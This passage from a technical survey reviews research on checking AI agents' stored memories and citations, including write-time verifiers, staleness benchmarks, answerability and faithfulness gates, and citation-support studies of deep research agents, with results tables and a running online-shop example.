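ConsistencyGate asks the model *K* times how strongly the context *c* supports a record *m*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages the ratings *s*:

*p*(*m* | *c*) = (1/*K*) Σ *s*ₖ

The recommended setting is five ratings and a threshold of 0.7. To test the system, Zhang and Li took facts from two sets of long conversations, LoCoMo and Multi-Session Chat. They made a false copy of each fact by changing one detail, such as the country someone had moved from, so half of the candidate records were false. When Qwen2.5-32B did the rating, false records fell to 34.1% of those admitted on LoCoMo and 36.7% on Multi-Session Chat.

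These two similar results come from very different kinds of error. By these figures, the model admitted 15 of 50 false records on LoCoMo and rejected 21 of 50 true ones. On Multi-Session Chat, it admitted 22 of 41 false records but rejected only 3 true ones. Zhang and Li attribute the many rejections on LoCoMo to its speakers often stating things indirectly or across several turns. The test was easier than normal use in one respect, because the correct facts were already in memory when the model looked there for context.

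On a third, artificial benchmark with short and clear contexts, only 1.2% of the admitted records were false. Asking the model ten times instead of once improved results there by at most about one percentage point, so the model seems to make most of its errors consistently.

MemTxn checks each record without calling a model. It accepts a new value only if the cited passage occurs in the source and contains all the words of the value in the same order. In a test built from chat histories, this rule accepted all 60 supported values and rejected all 179 false ones. A Qwen model doing the same job accepted 72 of the false values.

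Cui and colleagues made the false values by inserting a negation, reordering words or substituting words from elsewhere. A rule that requires a value's words to appear in the same order in the source text is sure to catch those changes, but it can't catch a deletion. If a customer writes "I don't want store credit", the value "want store credit" would pass because its words appear in the right order. The rule would also reject an accurate paraphrase.

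When two stored versions conflict, MemTxn shows the agent the later one. In an example from one of its benchmarks, an early record gives the French director Cédric Klapisch's citizenship as France and a later one gives it as Malaysia. The benchmark counts "Malaysia" as the right answer. This is a fair test of updating, but the example shows that a memory system can follow its sources perfectly and still be wrong about the world. Joshi describes the same limit in Eywa, which can preserve a customer's false or sarcastic remark and confirm that the customer made it, but can't tell whether the remark is true.

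Eywa requires dates, amounts, names and web addresses to match the source exactly, but allows looser wording elsewhere. Because it keeps the original messages, a developer can also trace a wrong answer to its cause, such as a message that never produced a record, a record that changed an amount, or the agent's use of a record about another person. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Eywa answered 90.2% of the LoCoMo questions correctly. That score measures the whole system, including its search, so it doesn't show how many false records the check stopped.

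MemIR's results have the same limitation. MemIR averaged 48.3 on BEAM-100K, a benchmark of long conversations, compared with 40.7 for the next best system. On questions the conversation doesn't answer, where the right response is to abstain, it scored 37.5 and the next best system scored 25. Its central rule is that every claim must link to a quoted passage. This rules out claims with no source, but a language model writes the claims, and a claim can go beyond the passage it links to.

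### DerivAudit: does the conversation support the record?

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, tested how well write-time checks handle records that memory systems actually produce. Their framework, DerivAudit, appeared in September 2026. It treats a record as a conclusion drawn from the conversation and breaks it into obligations, which are all the things that must be true for the record to be true. If *O*(*m*) is the set of obligations for a record *m*, and *E* is the evidence, then

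*Y*(*m*, *E*) = 1 if *E* supports every obligation in *O*(*m*), and 0 otherwise

The paper's example is "The user moved to Boston because of the new job." The evidence has to show that the user moved to Boston, got a new job, and moved because of the job. A conversation could easily establish the move and the job without connecting them, and *Y* would then be 0 even though every fact in the record is true.

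Liu and Zhao collected 400 unedited records that memory-writing models had produced from LoCoMo and HaluMem conversations. Each record cited its source passages. Two language models labelled every obligation, first using only the cited passages and then adding up to 12 earlier passages that a keyword search found in the same history. A third model settled disagreements. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels they sampled.

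The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5% of the LoCoMo records and 51% of the HaluMem records. Searching the wider history found the missing support for nearly 60% of these. A verifier that reads only the cited passages will therefore reject many records whose only fault is an incomplete citation. After the wider search, 17% of all LoCoMo records and 21% of all HaluMem records still lacked support, though the search may have missed some supporting passages.

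Many of the faulty records state a plan as a fact or attach a detail to the wrong thing. In one HaluMem conversation, Sharon Brown hopes to set up a sports academy, but the record describes her as actively building it. In a LoCoMo conversation, Tim is learning the violin and has been playing the piano again for about four months, but the record attaches the four months to the violin. The labelling models passed that record when given only its citations and failed it when given more of the conversation.

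Liu and Zhao then had three other models decide which records to admit. They used the 391 records with a settled label, of which 313 were supported and 78 were not. Each model judged the records from the citations alone, from the wider history, and from the wider history with the obligations listed.

| Model | Evidence and method | False support rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Citations only | 84.6% | 9.6% |
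| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Wider history | 80.8% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Wider history and obligations | 76.9% | 9.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Citations only | 66.7% | 16.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Wider history | 76.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Wider history and obligations | 59.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Citations only | 83.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Wider history | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Wider history and obligations | 88.5% | 2.6% |

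The verifiers admitted between 59% and just under 90% of the unsupported records. This is evidence against the view that checking records as they are written will keep unsupported ones out of memory. Without any check, all 391 records would have entered memory, 20% of them unsupported. With the best combination in the table, Gemma with the obligations listed, that share would have fallen to about 13.5%, but 19 true records would also have been rejected. None of the three models is a leading one, and stronger models may do better.

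With the wider history, Gemma and Llama kept more true records but also accepted more false ones, while Qwen's rates changed much less. Liu and Zhao investigated this with 70 groups of matched examples that let them move the evidence without changing the record. When the relevant facts were spread over several passages, Qwen rejected only 8.6% of the unsupported records when it judged them whole, and 11.4% when it had the obligations. When they replaced the relevant facts with unrelated text of the same length, Qwen accepted at most about 10% of the unsupported records, compared with 65% to 88% before, so the length of the text alone did not explain its errors. Finding the move and the job in the history seems to make a verifier more likely to accept that one caused the other.

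Checking each fact separately caught far fewer unsupported relations than checking the whole record at once. On another set of 512 examples, Qwen caught 16.5% of unsupported relations with separate checks and 60.8% with whole-record checks. Gemma caught none with separate checks and 93.7% with whole-record checks. Researchers already dispute the practice of checking claims in answers separately.

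### Why more checks can reject true memories

Each obligation on the list, like each part of a split claim, gives the verifier another chance to reject a true record. Suppose a record has five obligations, all true, and the verifier passes each true obligation 97% of the time. If its errors are independent, it passes the whole record with probability

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

It therefore rejects about 14% of true records of this kind, even though each check is right 97% of the time. It rejects fewer if the errors tend to fall on the same records.

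Liu and Zhao measured something similar by adding obligations to supported records, using true statements from other records of the same conversation. With four added, the admission rate fell from 99.4% to 98.1% for Qwen, from 97.4% to 35.5% for Llama, and from 93.3% to 2.6% for Gemma.

Independent mistakes at a rate of a few percent can't explain drops as large as Gemma's. One possible reason is that the test kept the same evidence when it added obligations, and that evidence may not have covered statements from other records. If so, the models were right to find those statements unsupported, and the experiment exaggerates the problem. Even so, a developer who adds checks should measure how many true records the system now rejects, as well as how many false ones it catches.

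### What distorted and missing memories do to answers

How strict the check should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does later. Liu and Zhao asked a model questions that depended on a record, and gave the model a correct version of the record, a distorted version or no record, keeping everything else the same.

| Model answering | Rise in failures with a distorted record | Rise in failures with no record |
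|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.0 points | 99.5 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.8 points | 92.8 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.2 points | 94.9 points |

Both errors ruined nearly every answer, as expected when the record was the only source for it. The damage would be smaller where the agent has other evidence, as *MemDoctor* found. The two columns also describe different failures. A model with a distorted record tends to give a wrong answer, whereas these models had to show beforehand that they could recognise a missing record. A support agent that detects that it has no record of a preference can ask the customer, but a false record gives it no cue to ask. For preferences, it is therefore probably better to reject too many records than too few. That doesn't hold for something the customer expects the agent to remember, such as an allergy.

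A record that passes the check can still become wrong later, because many systems rewrite their memories to merge or shorten them. Liu and Zhao followed records through repeated rewriting. After extraction, 8.4% of Gemma's records gave the wrong time for an event, and 15.8% misstated whether it was planned, uncertain or complete. By the fourth round, these shares had risen to 69.7% and 78.1%. Qwen's shares rose to more than 90%. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase, but each rewrite needs its own check. The system should compare the new version with the original conversation, since comparing it with the previous version would let small changes add up.

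### Provenance and quarantine

A system can check a rewritten record against the conversation only if it has kept the conversation, or at least the relevant passages. For the note about store credit, useful provenance would include the exact words, who said them, the date, and the order they concerned. A verifier or staff member comparing "It was a gift, so store credit is fine" with "The customer prefers store credit" has a good chance of noticing that the note turns a remark about one gift into a general preference.

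Provenance also helps with false records that get past checks, which the DerivAudit results suggest will be common. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* advises developers to check content against its source before passing it to the memory service, and to store the result with the record. It warns against asking the model that wrote the content how certain it is. If the system later detects a false statement, it should flag every record that the same agent wrote in that session, keep other agents from using those records until it has rechecked them, and notify any agent that may already have read them.

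AWS's memory service marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them, so that developers can trace how an error entered and where it spread. AWS offers this as guidance, without measurements of how well it works. MemTxn takes the more drastic step of restoring the whole memory to a saved earlier state. It did this without error in its tests, but it relies on something else to detect the fault first. Restoring can also undo good updates made since that state was saved.

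A verifier can also quarantine a doubtful record when it is first written, instead of storing it as fact or discarding it. The support agent could keep the store-credit note in a separate list that it doesn't use for decisions, and ask at the next return, "Would you like store credit again, or a refund to your card?" The customer can answer in a few seconds, and the question also covers the case where they did prefer store credit last year but have since changed their mind.

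## The case for checking memories when they are retrieved

Suppose a customer writes in May, "I'd always rather have store credit than a refund." The support agent saves this preference, and the note is accurate, so a check that day would pass it. In August the customer contacts the shop about a dishwasher, and the note can now mislead the agent in three ways:

- **It is out of date.** The customer has moved to a country where the shop doesn't deliver and can no longer spend the credit.
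- **It is irrelevant.** The customer only wants to know whether the warranty covers a leaking hose, but the search returns the note anyway and the agent offers credit.
- **The agent misreads it.** The customer wrote in July that they now want refunds on their card. The search returns both notes, and the agent follows the older one.

Checking the note in May couldn't have prevented any of this, because the note was still correct then. On this view, the agent should check a memory when it uses it. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) argues that an agent should treat a retrieved memory as a hypothesis until it has rechecked the memory against the current environment. The coding agent Claude Code works partly like this. It keeps standing notes about a project, but it can also open the project's files to confirm a detail. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026)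 points out that most memory systems settle an entry's validity once, when the agent writes it, and don't specify when the entry stops being valid.

Checking memories at retrieval also means the agent needs to check only the few notes it is about to use, because it already knows what the customer has asked. It gives the agent another chance to catch false records that the first check missed, and DerivAudit found that such misses are common.

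### How agents handle outdated and irrelevant notes

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested memory search on real facts that had changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. The memory held every version of each fact, and the questions asked for the current one. An ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the 468 test questions. This is expected, since "Sagan rides for Bora" and "Sagan rides for TotalEnergies" match the question about equally well.

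Outdated facts in the retrieved results can lead a model to answer incorrectly even when the current fact is ranked first. Murshed compared two set-ups that returned the same top result for every question. One had deleted the outdated versions, and the other still listed them lower down. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly with the first set-up and 32.7% with the second. GLM-4.6 answered 97.9% and 68.4% correctly.

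*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen models on questions that each came with four numbered statements. Given the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered every question correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated fact cut accuracy to 44.6% for the smaller model and 87.8% for the larger, even though the prompt explained that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. Every wrong answer gave the old value. The effect may be weaker for a customer's preferences, because the "current" facts in this test were invented, while the old ones often matched what the models had learned in training (for example, that Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*).

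Agents also neglect good notes and overuse irrelevant ones. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the correct value was among the retrieved notes in 55 difficult episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems return notes even when none is relevant, and that models then give them too much attention.

Changes are hardest to notice when nobody states them outright, as when a customer mentions moving abroad but says nothing about store credit. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind, such as a user who cycles to work and later breaks a leg. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave acceptable responses to 55.2% of the questions. When asked directly whether the old information still held, it was right 92% of the time if the new message concerned the same attribute (a new flat in another city, say) and 69%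 if the change followed indirectly, as with the broken leg. When the question assumed the old information was still true, these figures fell to 30% and 14%. A request such as "Please add the usual store credit" could mislead an agent in the same way.

Chao and colleagues' prototype remedy, CUPMem, runs mainly when a new message arrives. It looks for older memories that the message might affect and marks them as current, outdated, replaced or unknown. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, which is good evidence for revising memories early instead of waiting until the model answers. Most of its lead over Gemini came from questions with an outdated premise. On ordinary requests that depended on the change, it scored 32% and 43%, below Gemini's 71% and 55%. Newer models may do better on all of these.

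### Validity dates

The simplest aid is to record in each memory when the fact became true, when it stopped being true and when somebody last checked it. In Murshed's test, adding the year to each statement raised Qwen's accuracy from 32.7% to 98.3%, even with the outdated versions still present. An agent that sees the dates may therefore not need to delete outdated memories, at least when the facts are simple and the dates are right.

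Dates can also affect the search. One common method ranks each note by

score = similarity + *λ* · *d*^age

where *d* is a number below 1, so the second term shrinks as the note gets older, and *λ* sets how much age counts. This raised the share of questions with a current fact in first place from 46% to 78%. The formula treats all facts alike, however, and a customer's date of birth doesn't go out of date the way their address does.

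Some systems record this information but don't use it. Graphiti, a memory system with the same design as Zep, marks replaced facts as invalid, but its default search doesn't use the marks. On 150 of the test facts, it put a current fact first 34.7% of the time. When Murshed made the search use the marks, this rose to 83.3%, and the share of correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%. The two versions of Mem0 in the test returned no validity dates, so an agent using them couldn't compare the ages of its notes.

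Dates show which of two notes is newer, but if the customer never told the shop about moving abroad, the note from May is still the latest. The agent can learn about the move only by checking the source again.

### Rechecking at the source

An agent with hundreds of notes can't recheck them all, and agents seem to be bad at choosing which ones to recheck. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), an agent inherited six one-line notes about a business. One note warned against repeating a discount that had hurt customer retention, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. The agent could open the records behind two of the notes before deciding.

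Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, opened the record behind a warning in only 20% of episodes. When the warning was out of date, they followed it in 116 of 150 cases. Nakayashiki then replaced one of the agent's two choices with the relevant record. Decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, so the models used the correction once they saw it. Ten other models showed the same pattern.

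Telling the agents when each source had last changed made no clear difference. Dates had helped Murshed's models choose between two facts that were both in view, but here they showed only that several sources had changed, not which change affected the decision. Nakayashiki got much better results with a one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the options. Decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. The outdated note was one of three that stated a limit, so the instruction happened to cover it. It might help much less in a memory where the outdated notes don't state limits.

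Agents are also poor at judging when enough time has passed to look something up again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of 18 models with people's judgments about whether an agent should repeat a lookup after various delays. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model's agreement with people exceeded 65%, where guessing gives 50%. With timestamps, most models looked things up more often overall, including when people thought it unnecessary. Training on examples helped a great deal. The models tested are more than a year old. A developer can avoid the problem with fixed rules, such as requiring the agent to reread the refund policy before every refund.

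The customer is the source for a preference, so the support agent has to ask the customer again before it issues any credit. No other check would reveal how the move abroad affected that preference.

### SIRIN: a check before the answer and a check after it

*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit from August 2026 that puts two gates around an agent's use of memory. The answerability gate runs before the model writes anything, and estimates whether the retrieved memories contain enough to answer the question. The faithfulness gate runs afterwards. It receives the memories, the question and the answer, and estimates whether the answer follows from the memories. Each gate returns a score between 0 and 1, a label and, where available, evidence such as the unsupported words.

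Suppose the customer asks, "How did you refund me for the kettle?" If the search returns only a note about the kettle's delivery, the note fails the answerability gate and the system searches more widely. It may then find "The customer accepted store credit for the kettle." If the model writes, "You received store credit, which you always prefer," the faithfulness gate should flag the claim about preference, and the system tries again. The agent can therefore give the answer, retry or abstain.

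The detector in either gate can be a probe, an uncertainty method or a judge model that reads only the text. Parchiev and colleagues compared all three on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which experts marked the unsupported parts, and on SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions, some of which can't be answered from the passage. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

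| Detector | Unfaithful answers, RAGTruth questions | Unfaithful summaries, RAGTruth | Unfaithful answers, SQuAD 2.0 | Answerability, SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| DeBERTa-v3, a small trained judge | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge, untrained | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge, trained for the task | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
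| GPT-5.4-mini as judge, untrained | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Combined uncertainty methods | – | – | 0.69 | 0.58 |

A small model trained for the task beat a larger commercial one that wasn't, but training requires labelled examples, which a shop may not have. Probes were a reasonable substitute on RAGTruth. Uncertainty did poorly, especially at judging whether the supplied text could answer the question. This qualifies the case for relying on a model's own uncertainty, since a model can be quite sure of an answer that the text doesn't contain.

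Marking the exact unsupported words is harder. On a dataset built for this task, the trained Qwen judge reached an F1 of 74.8, while the untrained one scored zero.

### The result on LongMemEval

Parchiev and colleagues added the gates to SimpleMem, a memory system, and tested it on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories between a user and an assistant. Some of the questions draw on several sessions or depend on dates. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote all the answers. The gates used either probes on that model or GPT-5.4-mini as a text-only judge.

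With both gates and the text-only judge, accuracy on the answers the system gave rose from 62.4% to 79.3%. But the system declined 35.9% of the questions, so the two percentages cover different numbers of answers. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 64.1 and got about 51 right (79.3% of 64.1). The other rows are calculated from the published figures in the same way.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
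|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 62 | 38 | 0 |
| Answerability gate only, judge | 57 | 22 | 21 |
| Faithfulness gate only, judge | 55 | 25 | 20 |
| Both gates, judge | 51 | 13 | 36 |
| Both gates, probes | 51 | 16 | 33 |

Wrong answers fell from about 38 to 13, and right answers fell from about 62 to 51. Of the 36 questions the system declined, it would have answered about 24 wrongly and 12 correctly. Declining 36 questions at random would have left 40 right answers and 24 wrong, so the gates clearly pick out the weaker answers. If declining does no harm, the gates are worth having when a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Most refund questions would meet that condition, particularly if the agent can ask the customer or a colleague instead of declining.

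The gates also reduced wrong answers with two other memory systems, but they couldn't make up for a poor memory. With Mem0, wrong answers fell from 62 to 30 per 100 and right ones from 38 to 32, so nearly half of the answers it still gave were wrong. With LightMem, wrong answers fell from 50 to 23 and right ones from 50 to 41.

These figures may be somewhat optimistic. Parchiev and colleagues ranked the test questions by score and set each gate to turn away about the lowest fifth. A shop has to choose its cut-off before it knows what customers will ask, so it might decline many more or far fewer questions than it planned. They also report no separate result for retries, so the experiment shows the value of abstaining but not of searching again.

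A larger limitation is that both gates compare the answer only with the retrieved memories, not with the world. If the only relevant note retrieved is the one from May, both gates would pass the answer "store credit", because the note contains enough to answer "How does this customer like to be refunded?" and the answer follows from it. SIRIN can therefore catch irrelevant notes and misreadings, but it can catch an outdated note only if the search also returns something newer. Results on LongMemEval's questions about facts that changed would have been informative here, but Parchiev and colleagues include them only in the overall score.

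### MERMAID: evidence that later checks can reuse

Memory can also make verification better. EAVer reuses evidence within one text, and Cao, He and colleagues (2026), in *MERMAID*, keep it from one claim to the next:

1. A language model breaks the claim into subject, relation and object, and names its topic. For the recall, these might be "Norvik", "recalled" and "D40".
2. The system looks up the subject and object in its evidence memory. It first matches words, then ranks the matching passages by meaning.
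3. A second model reads whatever the memory returned. It then either gives a verdict or searches Wikipedia, Google or scientific papers, for up to five rounds.
4. The system saves the new evidence under the same names, with the search query and the time.

With GPT-5-mini, the memory cut searches and other tool calls across five benchmarks from 1,840 to 948 (48.5%). The reduction ranged from 26% on a set of scientific claims to 76% on BingCheck, where many claims share a subject. Macro-F1 for the verdicts also rose by 0.02 to 0.06 on each benchmark. The reduction in tool calls might be even larger for a shop's support agent, since its customers ask about the same few products.

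Evidence that one model collected can also help another. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.54 on FactCheck-Bench when it did its own searches, but it often got stuck repeating the same tool calls. It scored 0.65 with no tools and only the evidence that GPT-5-mini had gathered. Because that evidence came from checking the same benchmark, this test doesn't show how well old evidence works for checking new claims.

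### Ewe: checking while the model writes

*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea within a single answer. Its system, Ewe, gives the model a small working memory that starts with passages retrieved for the question and changes as the model writes. As the model completes sentences, Ewe pauses it to search for new passages and, less often, to check the latest sentence with VeriScore's claim extractor and verifier. If the sentence contains an unsupported claim, Ewe puts the correct information into the memory, deletes the sentence and has the model rewrite it.

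The memory holds several separate units, each storing the model's internal representation of one piece of text. At each layer, the model combines its current text with each unit separately and averages the results:

*h* = Σ *α*ᵢ*h*ᵢ / Σ *α*ᵢ

where *h*ᵢ is the result with unit *i*, and *α*ᵢ is a weight from the model's attention mechanism. One further term uses the current text alone, which makes long answers more fluent. Because the units are separate, the system can replace one without processing the others again.

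Chen and colleagues tested Ewe on four sets of questions that call for long factual answers. These are the VeriScore results with Llama-3.1-70B:

| Method | LongFact | Fava | AlpacaFact | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 |
| One search before writing | 72.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 43.8 |
| Ewe | 75.9 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 49.7 |

Much of the gain over the model alone comes from ordinary search, and Ewe adds another 1 to 6 points. A judge model found Ewe's answers about as helpful as the original model's. Using VeriScore both to correct and to grade the answers could inflate the results, since the model might learn only to satisfy that verifier. Chen and colleagues therefore compared VeriScore's verdicts with human ones, and agreement was no lower for Ewe's text than for text written after a single search. That comparison used only 120 human judgments.

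When Chen and colleagues increased the number of memory units, the share of supported claims fell. They think this is because the system discards the oldest unit first, so a larger memory keeps passages for longer after the answer has moved to another point. Such a passage may still be true but no longer relevant to the sentence the model is writing.

### When a stored verdict goes out of date

A more serious problem is that evidence MERMAID saved last year may be false today. Suppose the support agent checks in April whether Norvik has recalled the D40, finds that the notice covers only the D45, and stores "not recalled". In June, Norvik extends the recall to the D40. If the agent reuses its verdict in August, it will tell a customer that a faulty dishwasher is safe, and the claim will look verified.

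Cao and colleagues found that some of the claims on which MERMAID's verdicts differed from the benchmark's labels were time-sensitive. For example, whether Canadians work an average of 1,702 hours a year depends on the year. MERMAID records when each search was made, but it ranks stored passages by words and meaning, and Cao and colleagues describe no rule for expiring old ones.

How quickly stored evidence becomes outdated depends on its source. *TwinHash* (2026) describes a cache that saves the results of agents' tool calls for reuse. When an agent repeated a web search within the same task, 97% of the results were identical, but over 65 days 28.6% of queries returned something different. A different result doesn't always mean that a fact has changed, but the web provides no notification when facts do change. A database can provide one, and when the cache was notified of every change, it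 never returned an outdated result.

The shop can therefore reuse a check on an order until its database records a change to that order. A check that relied on a web page needs an expiry date, which could be years away for Einstein's birthplace but should be very soon for a recall. The agent should also store the recall notice with the verdict. When a customer asks about the D40 in August, the agent can't re-examine a stored "not recalled", but it can use a notice that is dated April and lists only the D45 to work out what to search for again.

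## Does a supporting citation make a claim reliable?

A deep research agent searches many sources and writes a long report with citations. Some researchers consider a claim in the report verified once someone confirms that the cited source supports it. Others argue that a claim can pass this check and still mislead the reader.

The case for relying on citations is that they make the verifier's job much smaller. Checking whether a cited page supports a sentence only requires reading that page, whereas checking whether the sentence is true requires deciding what to search for, when to stop and which sources to believe. Readers can also repeat the citation check by following the link, without trusting the agent or the verifier.

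Critics reply that sources can be wrong, chosen selectively or overstated. Suppose the online shop asks a deep research agent whether to keep stocking the Norvik D40, and the agent's report cites a magazine test in which the D40 was the quietest dishwasher. The magazine may have measured the noise badly. The agent may have ignored two other tests in which the D40 was loud. Or the magazine may have tested only six machines, while the agent's report calls the D40 "the quietest dishwasher you can buy".

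This dispute hardly matters when the cited source determines the fact. A shop's current policy document sets the refund window, so a sentence that matches the document is true. Most claims in research reports are about facts the source only reports, such as a magazine's description of how loud a dishwasher is, so they can match the source and still be false.

### Citation recall and citation precision

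Citation recall is the share of claims, among those that need a citation, that their cited sources support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to, at least in part. Suppose the report on the D40 has four sentences:

| Sentence | Cited sources | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The D40 uses 0.8 kWh per cycle | Energy label | Yes |
| It was the quietest of six machines in a 2025 test | Magazine, Norvik's website | Both do |
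| Its pump usually lasts ten years | Repair forum | No |
| Sales of small dishwashers are rising | None | – |

Two of the four sentences have support, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the four citations support their sentence, so citation precision is 75%. The uncited sentence about sales lowers recall but not precision. An irrelevant extra link on the first sentence would lower only precision. Neither measure depends on whether the sentences are true.

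*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) uses the same two terms differently, comparing the cited sources with a list of sources the report ought to cite. A small model wrote briefs on 63 research questions, each taken from a real paper whose reference list served as the standard. When the model saw 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, the share of its cited claims that the sources supported rose from 45% to 58%. When Chaganti gave the model the papers on the list instead of letting it search, the share rose from 37% to the same 58%.

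When the model could see enough text, it supported its claims equally well with or without the right papers. When it did its own search, it cited only about 40% of the papers on the reference list, and showing it more text didn't change that. Other sets of sources could also be good, but the result shows why you can't tell from a high support score what the agent failed to find.

### Links that work but don't support the claim

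Even by the narrower standard, many citations fail. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models using 130 research questions. A program extracted the cited sentences from each report and tried to open the links. A judge model then decided whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are the results for five of the models:

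| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Invented sources, such as the fake court cases that some lawyers have unknowingly cited, are therefore a small part of the problem for these models. The more common failure is harder to notice, because a reader who follows the link and skims the page will usually find the right subject and may not see that the page lacks the figure given in the report.

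More searching reduced the share of claims that the cited pages supported. For GPT-5.4, the share was 79% with a limit of two tool calls, 46% with a limit of 10, and 17% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% to 58% over the same range. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Models that search more may also write more specific claims, which are harder to support.

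As with VeriScore's "unsupported" label, a failed check doesn't mean a claim is false, because the judge gives contradicted and missing facts the same score. The judging instructions in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) also group "contradicted, missing, or unverifiable" facts together. Onweller and colleagues' program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which the model may not have meant it to cover. The percentages therefore measure how many claims a reader could trace to a source, and the share that is true could be considerably higher.

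### Which agent lost the support

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. Facts and citations can go astray at each step. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published in August, test each agent's output against what that agent received. For each sentence that needs a citation, the test works as follows:

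1. A judge model copies out the passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. The test discards any passage that came without a citation. If the remaining passages no longer support the sentence, the error is "uncited input reliance".
3. If the sentence itself has no citation, the error is an "uncited output".
4. The test keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer support it, the error is "insufficient citations".

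For example, one agent repeated a point from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders but dropped the link to the letter, so its output was uncited. Another described PwC's $1 billion investment in AI as about 0.5% of the firm's annual fee income. The agent's citation was insufficient because the press release it cited gives the amount but not the percentage.

Hirsch and colleagues applied the test to three open-source systems on 20 research tasks, sampling up to ten sentences per task from each kind of agent. The table shows the share of sampled outputs with an error.

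| Role | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, quoting one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summarising | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, which drafts the chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that condensed a single page made the fewest errors. AI-Q's search summaries each cover several pages, which may explain why they did so much worse than MS-Agent's. The models also varied in strength (AI-Q's orchestrator ran on GPT-5.2 and its researcher on a much smaller model), so the table doesn't show whether an agent made more errors because its role was harder or because its model was weaker.

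Hirsch and colleagues also traced citation errors in final reports back to the agent that introduced them. They checked the orchestrator first and, if it had made no error, moved to the agent that supplied the passage. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, although the researcher's error rate was more than twice as high. The orchestrator's errors go directly into the report, but the researcher's errors reach it only if the orchestrator uses the notes that contain them.

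About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the agent's input supported the sentence but the citations didn't show it, so a failed citation check often means that a reference was lost, not that the sentence is false. In TrajectoryKit, by contrast, hallucinations made up 95% of errors, and the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

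These findings suggested two simple changes to AI-Q. One replaced the researcher's notes with direct quotations from the pages they cited. The other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Hirsch and colleagues tested each change separately on 50 tasks:

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Quotations instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
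| Instruction to the orchestrator | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Each change raised citation recall by about 5 points without lowering the reports' general quality. The standard errors on the recall figures are 3 to 4 points, so the true gains could be quite a bit smaller or larger.

The instruction seems to have improved citation more than factual accuracy. Uncited outputs fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, while hallucinations rose from about 30% to 40%. Since the total number of errors fell only modestly, a rough calculation from these shares suggests that the number of hallucinations hardly changed. A developer could therefore raise citation recall without much reducing the number of false statements in the reports.

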